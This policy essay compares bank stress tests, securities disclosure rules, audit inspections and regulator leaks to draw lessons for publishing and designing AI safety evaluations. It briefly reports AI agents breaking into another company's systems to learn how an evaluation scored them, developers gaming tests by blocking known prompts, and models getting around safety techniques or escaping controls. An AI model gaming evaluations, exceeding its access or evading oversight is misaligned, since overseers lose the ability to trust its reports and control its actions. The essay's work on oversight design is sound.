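Publishing a bad result about a frontier model is more likely to build trust if people already know what will follow from it. A developer could commit in advance that if a model gives experts substantial help with biological weapons, only vetted users will have access to those abilities until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the model's filters. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5, publishing worrying biological results and selling the public a filtered version. But Anthropic chose the remedy and judged its adequacy itself, whereas in 2009 supervisors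 set each bank's target and had to approve its plan. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is closer to the power those supervisors had.

Remedies are also harder to guarantee for AI models than for banks. The Treasury could promise to fill any gap in a bank's capital because money from any source would fill it, but no government has a stock of working safeguards to lend to developers. If a model fails a test and nobody knows how to fix it, the only dependable remedy is to delay its release or limit who can use it, and the developer loses revenue either way. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to dispute whether the model failed, so it is important to set the threshold before the test.

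Announcing the publication date in advance could help too. European banks hurried to raise capital in 2011 because they knew when the results were coming and what score they needed. An AI developer with the same information would have a reason to repair its safeguards before the results came out. But it might instead train the model to do well on the test without making it safer, much as a bank might pick loans to suit the test scenario. It is therefore difficult to decide how much companies should know about a test beforehand.

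The 2011 test is the best argument for publishing details along with a verdict, because outsiders could replace its mild scenario with their own. To do the same with a dangerous-capability evaluation, they would need to know which version of the model the developer tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it had at each task, how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, and what score would have counted as dangerous. A reader who considered the threshold too lenient could then apply a stricter one. Little of this information would help an attacker. The test prompts might, so a supervisor or vetted outsiders could check those in private. Publishing details lets outsiders discover when a pass is weaker evidence than it seems, but it does not guarantee confidence, as the fall in bank shares in July 2011 showed.

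The argument for vague results is much weaker for AI. A bank's survival depends partly on what people believe about it, so a weak bank that gets an undeserved pass may keep its funding and recover. A model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous when everyone believes it can't. Safe models also don't offset dangerous ones the way good banks offset bad ones in the example. If a supervisor passed 40 safe models and 40 dangerous ones, the public would still face the danger from all 40 dangerous models. The people who might be harmed have not agreed to share this risk in return for protection, so they have no insurance for secrecy to preserve.

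The Hirshleifer effect could still apply to people who do share the financial risk. Suppose several developers set up a common fund to compensate victims of an accident. If a published test showed that one company's model was far riskier than the rest, the others might leave, and the fund might be too small when victims needed it. Hiding the result would keep the fund together, but the riskiest developer would pay no more than the safest and would have less reason to improve. The developers could avoid both problems by agreeing, before anyone sees the results, to stay in the fund for several years and to have companies with worse results pay more.

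## Should a company know how it will be tested?

A regulator can publish the results of a test without publishing the test itself. For years the Federal Reserve announced how each large bank had done in its stress test but kept most of the calculation secret, mainly because it worried that banks would game the test. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of its models, the equations that estimate a particular bank's losses in an imaginary recession. From 2019 it gave more detail on some equations and showed how the models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In 2026 it committed to publishing the models almost in full.

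### How a bank can game a published model

Suppose a bank has $10 billion to lend and can choose between mortgages and loans to hotels. The Federal Reserve's model predicts that the mortgages would lose 5% in the test's recession, and the bank agrees. The model predicts a 3% loss on the hotel loans, but the bank's own analysts, who know the borrowers, expect 9%. If the bank can read the model's equations, it will see that switching to hotel loans cuts its losses in the test from $500 million to $300 million. In a real recession, the switch would raise its expected losses from $500 million to $900 million. The bank can do this while reporting only correct figures.

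Banks have had more to gain from this since 2020, when the Federal Reserve began using the test to set each bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold above the basic minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% and its planned dividends come to 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%. The hotel loans could therefore let the bank hold less capital against a riskier portfolio.

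Some banks have used what they knew about a stress test to improve their results without becoming much safer. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, describes "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s, which were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they offered little real protection, because renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive as a recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who used to lead its bank supervision, uses this example to warn against publishing the models that supervisors use to project losses. But the banks were able to do this while those models were still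 largely secret, because they knew roughly what kind of recession to expect.

### When secrecy helps and when it backfires

Secrecy also has a drawback, because a bank that cannot predict the test may avoid useful lending for fear of failing. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) uses a mathematical model to weigh this drawback against the risk of gaming. In the model, as an earlier draft describes it (Leitner and Williams, 2020), the bank knows how a risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imprecise estimate. The bank sometimes wants the asset even when society would be better off without it.

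If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys whatever will pass, including assets it knows are bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to guess whether an asset will pass. Let *p* be its chance of passing, *u* the bank's gain if it passes and *c* the bank's cost if it fails, such as a fall in its share price. The bank buys the asset only if *pu* is at least (1 − *p*)*c*. Good assets are more likely to pass than bad ones, so secrecy makes the bank use what it knows about an asset's quality. But if *c* is large, the bank may turn down good assets as well.

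A simplified example shows what the choice between the two policies depends on. Two banks can each make 100 good loans and 100 bad ones, and one bad loan does as much harm as one good loan does good. Banks must get rid of loans that fail the test. The cautious bank loses nine times as much when a loan fails as it gains when one passes, so it makes a loan only if the chance of passing is at least 90%. The bold bank loses only a third as much as it gains, so a 25% chance is enough. A strict pass mark passes 80% of good loans and 20% of bad ones, while a lenient one passes 95% of good loans and 80% of bad ones.

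| Test | Cautious bank keeps | Bold bank keeps | Good loans minus bad, both banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, strict | Nothing | 80 good | 80 |
| Secret, lenient | 95 good | 95 good, 80 bad | 110 |
| Published, strict | 80 good, 20 bad | 80 good, 20 bad | 120 |
| Published, lenient | 95 good, 80 bad | 95 good, 80 bad | 30 |

If the regulator could set a separate pass mark for each bank, it should keep the test secret. A lenient mark for the cautious bank and a strict one for the bold bank would produce 175 good loans and no bad ones. This matches one of the draft's main results, that a regulator that can freely adjust the pass mark always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure. If the regulator must use the same mark for both banks, publishing the strict test is best. Leitner and Williams similarly find that disclosure can be better when banks differ enough from one another.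 It can also be better when something outside the regulator's control fixes the pass mark at a level that scares banks away from good assets.

The result also depends on how much harm a bad loan does. If one bad loan cancelled out five good ones, each bank would do more harm than good under the published strict test (80 − 5 × 20 = −20). The secret strict test would still score 80.

The regulator could also choose partial disclosure, promising to tell banks its model's rating of an asset only when that rating is especially high. Banks can then treat silence as a mild warning. The 2023 version finds that some partial disclosure may be best if, for example, banks have a large appetite for risk. But the regulator has to keep its promise, and banks whose assets it rates highly will still take too much risk. The draft also covers only a single test, so it cannot show what happens when a regulator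 revises its models every year and banks keep studying them.

### Why the Federal Reserve changed course

Banks won disclosure mainly with a legal argument. In December 2024 several of their trade associations sued the Federal Reserve. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter Stress Test NPR* (2026) argues that the models and scenarios have the force of law because they determine binding capital requirements. American agencies must normally publish such rules in draft and consider comments. The Federal Reserve announced in the same month as the lawsuit that it would revise the test, and later committed to publishing the models and scenarios for comment.

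The Federal Reserve issued detailed proposals in October 2025, along with the models. In February 2026 it voted to leave every bank's stress capital buffer unchanged until 2027 so that it could first correct any faults that commenters found, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). In the 2026 test, which the Fed still ran, total capital at the largest banks fell by less than in any test since 2020, but the buffers did not change, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*.

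On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve adopted the final rules by six votes to one, with Barr opposed. They largely follow the proposals, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report. From 2028 a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two tests. The Federal Reserve expects its changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements.

Anyone can now see most of what goes into the test. Aiken and colleagues list what the proposals would make public:

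- **The models.** The Federal Reserve publishes the equations, the variables and the coefficients, which are the numbers that determine how much each variable matters. It also explains its assumptions, the models' limitations and the alternatives it considered.
- **Important changes to the models.** It asks for comments before using them. A change counts as important if it could move any bank's capital ratio after the test by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1.
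- **The scenarios.** It publishes a draft around 15 October, takes comments for at least 30 days and settles the final version by 15 February.
- **Guides for writing future scenarios.** These cover nine variables. Unemployment must peak at 10% or more, for example, and commercial property prices must fall by 30% to 45%.

The proposed calendar includes a useful protection against gaming. The test used to start from banks' balance sheets on 31 December. The proposals moved this date to 30 September, which leaves time for comments and fixes the balance sheets before banks see the draft scenario. A bank therefore cannot rearrange its loans to suit that year's recession. But it can study the equations all year and use the guides to estimate how severe the next scenario will be.

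### Bowman's case and Barr's

Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, thinks secrecy made the test less fair and less accurate. According to the ABA Banking Journal, she criticised its "limited transparency", large swings in results and lack of a meaningful appeals process, and was disappointed that changing them had taken a lawsuit. A bank can hardly challenge an error in an equation it cannot see. Aiken and colleagues expect academics and analysts to help improve the models, and investors to use them to judge each bank's risks. They also concede that banks might rely on the same models, and that risks could build up in areas the test treats mildly while an important correction waits for comments.

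Two provisions in the final rules came from public comments, according to Campbell's *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (2026). But few outsiders may comment. The Federal Reserve received only five comments on its draft scenarios for 2026, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*.

Barr's main objection, besides gaming, is that the test will stagnate. Banks keep inventing new products, and the models will fall behind if every important change requires a public consultation. He points to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that financed much of the American mortgage market. Before the 2008 crisis, their supervisor's stress test became formulaic and missed their growing risks. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called the freeze on capital buffers an example of stagnation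 already under way. The freeze is weak evidence of stagnation because it was a temporary measure while the rules were being changed. Better evidence will come when a new risk appears and the Federal Reserve has to decide whether it can wait for a consultation before changing the models.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also predicts that comments will only push capital requirements down, because banks will object to the parts of the test that are too harsh but not to those that are too lenient. Six trade associations did call elements of the 2026 draft scenario "overly severe", according to FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. But the final scenarios were substantially similar to the drafts, so the pressure had little effect on them that year.

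The two sides also disagree about capital. Barr says the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. Aiken and colleagues include a new revenue model that mostly offsets this increase, and estimate that buffers would have fallen by only 0.23 percentage points on average. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model relies partly on the industry's own estimates. Both figures measure changes the Federal Reserve made to the models when it published them, and nobody has yet measured how much capital requirements will fall because banks can read the models.

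Barr would prefer to stop using the test to set capital requirements and to raise the fixed requirements instead. The legal case for publishing the models would then disappear, and the Federal Reserve could keep them secret while still publishing each bank's results. But fixed requirements would reflect each bank's risks less closely.

### What should an AI developer see in advance?

AI supervisors would face the same legal pressure if their tests had binding consequences. A developer has a fairly weak claim to see a test that only helps a supervisor decide what to ask next, but a much stronger one if failing the test can block a release, as it could under the MONITOR Act. The public would also want to know what standard the government was applying.

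But a supervisor can publish the standard, including what a test measures, how it scores the answers and what score counts as dangerous, without publishing any of the questions. Outsiders need the standard to judge what a pass means. Published questions can end up in training data, even by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of web text.

Knowing a test in advance distorts the result in a direction that depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology test will look more dangerous than it is, while safeguards adjusted to block known test requests will look more effective than they are. Suppose a supervisor tries 200 requests for help with weapons on a filter that normally stops 70% of such requests. If the developer knows 100 of them in advance and blocks them, the filter will stop those 100 and about 70 of the others, for a score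 of 85%. Someone who words a request differently will still get through 30% of the time.

The bank model suggests a similar division for AI developers, although they are not banks. A developer that doesn't know the standard may block ordinary biology questions to be safe, hindering legitimate researchers, much as a bank might refuse good loans. Publishing the standard should reduce this overblocking. Publishing the exact test requests would reduce it further, but it would also show the developer which weaknesses it could ignore and still pass. That risk is too great where a mistaken pass could contribute to mass deaths, just as secrecy is better in the bank example when one bad loan outweighs five good ones.

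There are three practical ways to publish a standard without giving away the test.

| Design | How a company could still game it | What outsiders can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public method, private questions | By learning the questions from a leak or from earlier tests | The method and the pass mark | Trusted people must check the questions |
| New questions each time | By training for the predictable style of question | The method, and old questions if the supervisor releases them | Experts must keep writing questions of equal difficulty |
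| Release after use | By training for similar questions in the next test | The questions, answers and scoring, but only afterwards | The supervisor can't reuse the questions |

Private test questions become less useful with repeated use. If a developer runs the test on its own computers, it can record every question, and even a trustworthy developer may accidentally include the records in later training data. The supervisor could run the test on its own machines instead, but it might then need a copy of the model's weights, which could be stolen.

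Changing the questions limits the damage from any one leak but makes scores harder to compare. If a model stops 90% of harmful requests one year and its successor stops 80% the next, the safeguards may have got worse or the requests may have got harder. Testers can repeat a few questions to find out, but those are the ones developers are most likely to have seen.

Releasing questions after use lets outsiders find wrong answers and unfair scoring. The order of events matters, as it does with the Federal Reserve's new calendar, so the developer should hand over a fixed version of the model before anyone outside the test sees the questions. The supervisor can also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions beforehand, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, so that outsiders can later confirm that it released the real ones. This design doesn't work for requests that draw out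 help with weapons, since those stay dangerous after the test.

A supervisor can combine these designs. For weapons tests, it could publish the method and the pass mark, replace the requests regularly and let vetted biologists inspect them in private. For less dangerous subjects, it could release each set of questions after use, then compare results on old and new questions to detect gaming. If a filter stops every request from an earlier test but only 70% of new ones of similar difficulty, the developer has probably blocked the old requests without fixing the underlying weakness.

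Testers need to keep the questions and scoring software out of the model's reach, as well as hidden from the developer. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had broken into another company's systems, apparently in large part to learn how an evaluation scored them.

Keeping the questions private does not resolve one of Bowman's complaints, because a developer that fails cannot tell whether the test was wrong. An independent panel could hear appeals by examining the disputed questions and the model's answers, and could order a new test with different questions if it found a mistake. The developer would learn whether its appeal had succeeded without seeing questions the supervisor still needed.

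## What do securities laws show about telling everyone at once?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires publication by default and allows some secrecy, whereas bank supervisors keep most information secret. Publicly traded companies must regularly tell investors about their business and its risks, and generally may not tell favoured investors first. But what they must disclose depends on what matters to investors, who may have little to lose from an accident that kills other people.

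### One audience, with exceptions

Until 2000, American companies often shared their results early with analysts and large shareholders, who could then trade before other investors heard the news. The SEC restricted this with Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). If an executive deliberately gives material information to a broker, a fund manager or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time. If the executive discloses it by accident, the company must publish it promptly, normally within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the disclosure.

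Under Regulation FD, a company can still share nonpublic information with its lawyers, its bankers, regulators, and anyone who agrees to keep it confidential. A listed AI developer could therefore show METR an unreleased model's test results under a confidentiality agreement without publishing them. It could not show them to a fund manager who was free to trade. The rule is compatible with a tier of vetted outsiders, but they could not trade on what they learned.

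The SEC also lets companies withhold some trade secrets. When a company files an important contract, it can black out terms that it treats as confidential, but only if they are not material. The company doesn't need permission first, although SEC staff can ask for the full text and challenge the redaction. California's SB 53 is looser because a developer can redact a trade secret even if it is important for judging safety, and no official routinely sees the original.

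Another exception covers companies about to sell shares to the public for the first time. They can submit drafts of their registration statement, Form S-1, in confidence, so that SEC staff can criticise them before competitors read them. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish the statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where executives promote the shares to investors. Anyone can then compare the versions and see what changed during the review, whereas outsiders rarely see how a bank's examiners influenced its conduct.

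### How materiality works

American courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may not happen, they weigh its probability against its magnitude. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) traces these two tests to the Supreme Court cases *TSC v. Northway* and *Basic v. Levinson*, and points out that people who study AI risk reason in much the same way.

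The resemblance ends when the harm falls on people other than shareholders. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance this year of causing a disaster that would cost the public $20 trillion. The expected harm to the public is $20 billion. Shareholders are not liable for the company's debts, so the most they can lose is the $500 billion their shares are worth. Their expected loss is $500 million, or 0.1% of their investment, and ordinary trading often moves a share price by more than that in a day. If the disaster would cost $40 trillion instead, the expected harm to the public doubles, but the shareholders' expected loss stays the same.

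Shareholders would lose even less if the victims could not prove that the model caused the harm. But a copyright lawsuit could easily be material to investors even though it endangers nobody.

This arithmetic does not determine how a court would rule, because companies must also consider effects that are harder to measure, such as damage to their reputation. A global disaster would also hurt a fund that owns shares in most large companies much more than the example suggests. But materiality normally concerns the value of the company's own securities, so a developer could honestly conclude that a grave risk to the public was not material.

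### The 2023 rule on cyber incidents

News of a cyberattack can help both investors and other attackers, just as news of a flaw in a model's safeguards can help both the public and criminals. A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to publicly report a material cyber incident within four business days, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing major events. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the incident. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision.

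The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the business. The SEC had also proposed requiring companies to say whether the attack was still under way, whether they had fixed the problem and whether the attack had compromised any data. It dropped these proposals after commenters warned that the details could help attackers. Companies can also leave out technical information about their systems, their weaknesses and their planned response if disclosing it would hinder that response.

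The SEC would not let companies wait until they had contained a cyberattack before disclosing it. In the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023), it accepted that disclosure might tip off attackers, but thought investors' need for timely information justified the risk. Delay can also let employees, or the attackers themselves, trade on the news before other investors hear it.

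The US Attorney General can postpone publication by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC rule requires cybersecurity risk and incident disclosures*. The Attorney General can add another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances, a final 60 if the risk to national security continues, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*. After those 120 days, the company would need a special exemption from the SEC.

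AT&T was the first company known to have used this power, according to ComplianceHub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*. In April 2024 the company learned that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. It told the public on 12 July, after the Justice Department twice approved a delay.

This arrangement has an advantage over most AI disclosure rules because a company that believes secrecy is safer cannot delay publication on its own. An official outside the company has to agree, give a reason and accept a time limit. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer decides for itself what to redact on security grounds, and the redaction can last indefinitely.

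The rule could also make the public better informed about AI incidents than some AI regulators are. In the earlier example, a company discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has copied its model's weights. Suppose that its shares are listed and that on Wednesday it decides the theft is material, as it probably would, because the weights are among its most valuable assets. It must then tell investors by Tuesday 9 March, three days after its deadline for telling the EU's AI Office and six days before the thief attacks the French hospital. The company would not yet owe California's emergency agency a report, so the agency would have to rely on the public Form 8-K.

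However, the rule covers only unauthorised activity on or through a company's information systems. It probably would not have applied to the year when Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its feedback platforms, because the company had given the people using those platforms access.

### How companies have used the rule

Companies have filed few of these reports. In the two years after the SEC clarified the rule in May 2024, 29 companies reported material incidents under Item 1.05, and 50 used a voluntary category, Item 8.01, instead. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* cites these figures from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton.

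Five financial trade groups see this shift as proof that investors don't need the mandatory category. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they complain that the rule has confused companies and led some to report incidents they did not expect to matter. But SEC staff had told companies to use the voluntary category for immaterial incidents, so companies may have shifted only because they followed that advice. Some may also prefer the voluntary category because it lets them announce an attack without admitting it was material.

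Outsiders can rarely check whether companies meet the deadline. The data vendor edgar.tools analysed 71 filings and found that only 12 gave the date the company decided the incident was material, which is when the deadline period begins. Nine of those 12 were on time. An AI rule could avoid this problem by requiring a developer to report the date it discovered an incident and the date it judged the incident serious.

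Strauss and colleagues think the rule, combined with strong enforcement, has worked. They find that companies now disclose incidents more promptly and comparably, and seem to put more resources into security. But better security is harder to demonstrate than better reporting, and the filing counts cannot show whether companies suffer fewer successful attacks.

### The campaign to repeal it

The same five trade groups petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 in May 2025, and one of them, the Bank Policy Institute, renewed the call in June 2026. It argued that frontier AI models expose companies to unprecedented threats (Roland, 2026, *US SEC should cancel 2023 cyber disclosure rules, banking group says*). According to American Banker, the institute fears that AI lets attackers turn a public announcement into a working attack at machine speed. An official at another of the groups, the Independent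 Community Bankers of America, added that AI systems could monitor SEC filings, pick out companies already in trouble and scan their computers for weaknesses.

The groups still want banks to report attacks to their regulators in confidence. In their letter, they argue that four business days is too short for government agencies to assess a threat and warn other companies before the attackers learn they have been detected. They also consider the Attorney General's power too hard to use, because a company has to explain the incident to federal agencies when it knows least about it.

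Their most concrete complaint is about extortion. A ransomware gang once reported its victim to the SEC to press it to pay. A partner at Debevoise told American Banker that a filing also weakens a company in ransom negotiations, because it confirms that the attack was serious. His firm helped prepare a letter in favour of repeal, but his point doesn't depend on his being neutral.

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory reporting, replied that the rule does not require companies to reveal which weakness the attackers used or how they got in. In his view, confidential reports give defenders technical details, while public ones let investors judge how well a company manages its risks. DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) adds that standardised public data helps the wider cybersecurity field as well as investors.

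American Banker also cites two reports that found AI less useful to attackers than the banks fear. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in 2024 that AI mostly sped up familiar methods of attack, though it expected more attacks overall. In January 2025 Google's threat-intelligence team, which had studied misuse of the company's AI, found that AI had not yet changed hacking as much as people sometimes claimed. Both reports predate the models of late 2026 and are poor evidence about them. Anthropic states in its stock-market filing that attackers have already used AI to find vulnerabilities and evade detection in high-profile attacks.

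But better AI does not clearly strengthen the case for secrecy. A list of recent victims is most useful to attackers when scanning takes so many resources that they have to choose their targets. If automated scanning comes to require few enough resources, they can scan every bank all the time and gain little from the list. A bank that is still recovering from one attack may be easier to hit again. That is a reason to allow short delays in disclosure, and perhaps to make them easier to obtain, but it is a weaker reason to hide the attack from investors permanently.

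The rule was still in force in June 2026, while the SEC was reviewing its disclosure requirements more broadly. Repeal is a real possibility because the chairman, Paul Atkins, wants simpler disclosure, and Hester Peirce, a commissioner who voted against the rule in 2023, is now in the majority.

### Audit inspections, and a threat to publish

American audit regulation combines private criticism with a threat of publicity. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It reviews a sample of each firm's audits and publishes the serious faults it finds, without naming the clients. It keeps criticism of the firm's quality controls, such as how the firm supervises its staff, private for 12 months, and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem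 to the board's satisfaction by then.

The public can wait much longer than 12 months to see such criticism, because firms have 12 months to fix the problems and the regulator then has to decide whether the fixes are good enough. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticism of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008. This was the first time it had published such criticism of one of the four largest firms.

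Audit firms do seem to have reason to avoid publication. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that smaller firms lost market share after the PCAOB published criticism of their quality controls. It is harder to show that the threat of publication improves audits, because every inspected firm faces it and researchers have no obvious comparison group. If a firm avoids publication, outsiders learn neither what was wrong nor how demanding the PCAOB was. Firms can also respond to pressure by cheating, as KPMG did when it obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review.

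An AI supervisor could use a similar threat for faults in a developer's management, such as safety testers who report to the executive in charge of sales. Twelve months would be too long, because a developer can release several models in a year. The supervisor could also publish how many criticisms it had made of each developer and how long the developer took to fix the faults. Outsiders could then see whether the supervisor was doing anything, and developers would still have most of their incentive to fix faults quickly, because doing so would keep the details private.

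### When a bank may not tell its investors

A listed bank must follow both securities law and bank secrecy rules. The secrecy rules bar it from publishing its examination findings, which are confidential supervisory information (CSI), but some of those findings would matter to investors, such as the finding that Silicon Valley Bank's board was ineffective.

Banks can often avoid the conflict by reporting a fact without mentioning the examiners. If examiners find that a bank has overvalued its property loans, the bank has to correct its accounts, and investors see the loss without needing to know who noticed the error. This does not work when investors would want to know the examiners' opinion itself, such as a judgment that the board is ineffective, because a bank's accounts do not record such opinions.

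The Supreme Court eased the conflict in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), which held that investors cannot use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, though they can still sue over half-truths. A bank that stays silent about its risk management is therefore safer than one that praises it after examiners have criticised it. The second bank may have misled its investors, and the CSI rules prevent it from disclosing the criticism. Because saying very little is safest, bank secrecy can also reduce what a bank discloses about matters that are not secret.

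Formal enforcement orders cause less trouble because the agencies publish them. For other cases, the OCC has asked for comments but has not yet proposed a solution.

Lawmakers could prevent the same conflict over AI. If a supervisor privately orders a listed developer to postpone a model until it repairs the safeguards, the delay would reduce the company's revenue, so investors may need to know about it. The law could let the developer disclose any supervisory decision that limits its business, along with the practical effect, while keeping the technical reasons confidential. Otherwise the developer might have to invent a vague explanation for the delay, which could mislead investors.

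### What AI developers have told investors

Companies have mostly used their Form 8-K filings to publicise good news about AI. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They used an AI model to classify the tone of those with enough text, and it labelled 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Most concerned commercial agreements and financial results, and few mentioned safety. The largest technology companies made very few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon and 12 from Meta.

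The study shows that investors were learning little about AI safety from these announcements. It doesn't prove that companies hid anything material, because a company with few serious AI failures would also file mostly good news, and an automated label for tone is a crude measure.

Strauss and colleagues propose five changes. The SEC would explain which AI events are material, create a separate item for them on Form 8-K, require a yearly section on how companies manage AI, and prosecute misleading claims about AI. The fifth change would make it harder for very large companies to stay private. In 2012 the number of shareholders a company can have without registering with the SEC rose from 500 to 2,000, and a fund that pools money from many investors can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the fund's investors instead.

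The proposed Form 8-K item would apply when an AI failure meaningfully affected a company's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. It would cover a model that misprices loans, but it could easily miss a model's failed attempt to evade its developer's controls, because that might cost the company nothing even though it would matter a great deal to a safety regulator.

The yearly section could also turn into boilerplate. According to the trade groups' letter, companies' descriptions of how they manage cyber risk have grown similar, partly because companies copy one another. In any case, the SEC is unlikely to act soon, because Atkins declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks.

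The concern about private companies has since become less pressing. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1, and the filing became public on 26 October. OpenAI had lawyers working on a listing by September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing describe risks. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It explains that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in future models. It also admits that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their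 alignment may decline. A catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

The State of AI, a website, had expected Anthropic's lawyers to describe catastrophe in terms of regulatory exposure, damage to reputation and legal liability, but the filing was more direct than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still considers it too mild. He found only brief references to existential risk and thought the company played down the danger to sound normal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so investors who read only the filing might well underestimate how worried he is.

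The filing is more useful on who controls the company. According to Mowshowitz, it shows that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to keep the company to its mission. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules require a developer to explain its voting arrangements in such detail, even though those arrangements determine who could stop a dangerous release.

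When a company warns that something could go wrong, investors learn little about how likely it is or whether it has already happened. Courts have started to penalise companies for warnings that treat a past event as hypothetical. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had discovered a flaw that exposed users' private data, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An AI developer might face a similar claim if it warned that a model "could" escape its controls when one already had. Securities law may therefore make some safety incidents public, but only those that matter to investors.

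*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus, for the risks to everyone else. That prospectus could have to disclose any fact that a reasonable person whom the model might harm would consider important. It would then have to include the gap in Anthropic's biological filters, even if the gap never cost the company a dollar. Enforcing this requirement would be harder than defining it. Investors who bought shares have money at stake, and they can sue the company over a material falsehood in its S-1 without proving that it meant to deceive them. Members of the public usually have no financial loss to claim until the harm has happened, so a public official would have to enforce the second prospectus on their behalf.

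## How often does information held by regulators leak, and what limits the damage?

Information given to a regulator instead of published stays secret only if the regulator can protect it. American financial regulators have lost confidential material to hackers, to their own employees, and to former employees who went to work for companies they used to inspect. The known cases are not enough to estimate how often this happens. Several of the leaks were large because one login or one employee could reach far more information than any single task required, which was avoidable.

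### Hackers

The most serious recent break-in at a bank supervisor was at the OCC. Hackers got into the email accounts of about 103 officials and could read roughly 150,000 emails from May 2023 to February 2025, according to *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025). They reached the mailboxes through a single service account, a login meant for software, with administrator privileges, according to a letter from the OCC (2025) to bank chief executives.

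The hackers had access for about 21 months before anyone noticed. Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, alerted the OCC, which disabled the account within a day. Two weeks later the OCC announced that a "limited number" of accounts were involved and that it saw no sign of an effect on the financial sector. In April the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

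Banks also worried about what else the hackers might have. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) found that banks regularly send the OCC reports on their cyber defences and known weaknesses. In mid-April the OCC still had not told them what kinds of data the hackers had taken, and some banks had learned the scale of the breach from the press. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the agency information electronically. Citigroup, which was under an OCC enforcement order, kept sending it. Examiners working inside the banks could still see what they needed, but a former OCC enforcement lawyer called the banks' refusal "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority". A leak can therefore weaken supervision even if nobody misuses the stolen documents.

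No bank run followed, although the hackers had the kind of information that supervisors keep secret to prevent one, most likely because they were spying and did not want to publish what they found. A bank may suffer less immediate harm if a foreign government obtains its secrets than if a newspaper prints them. The reverse could easily be true for an AI developer, since a government that steals a model's weights has every reason to keep quiet and use them.

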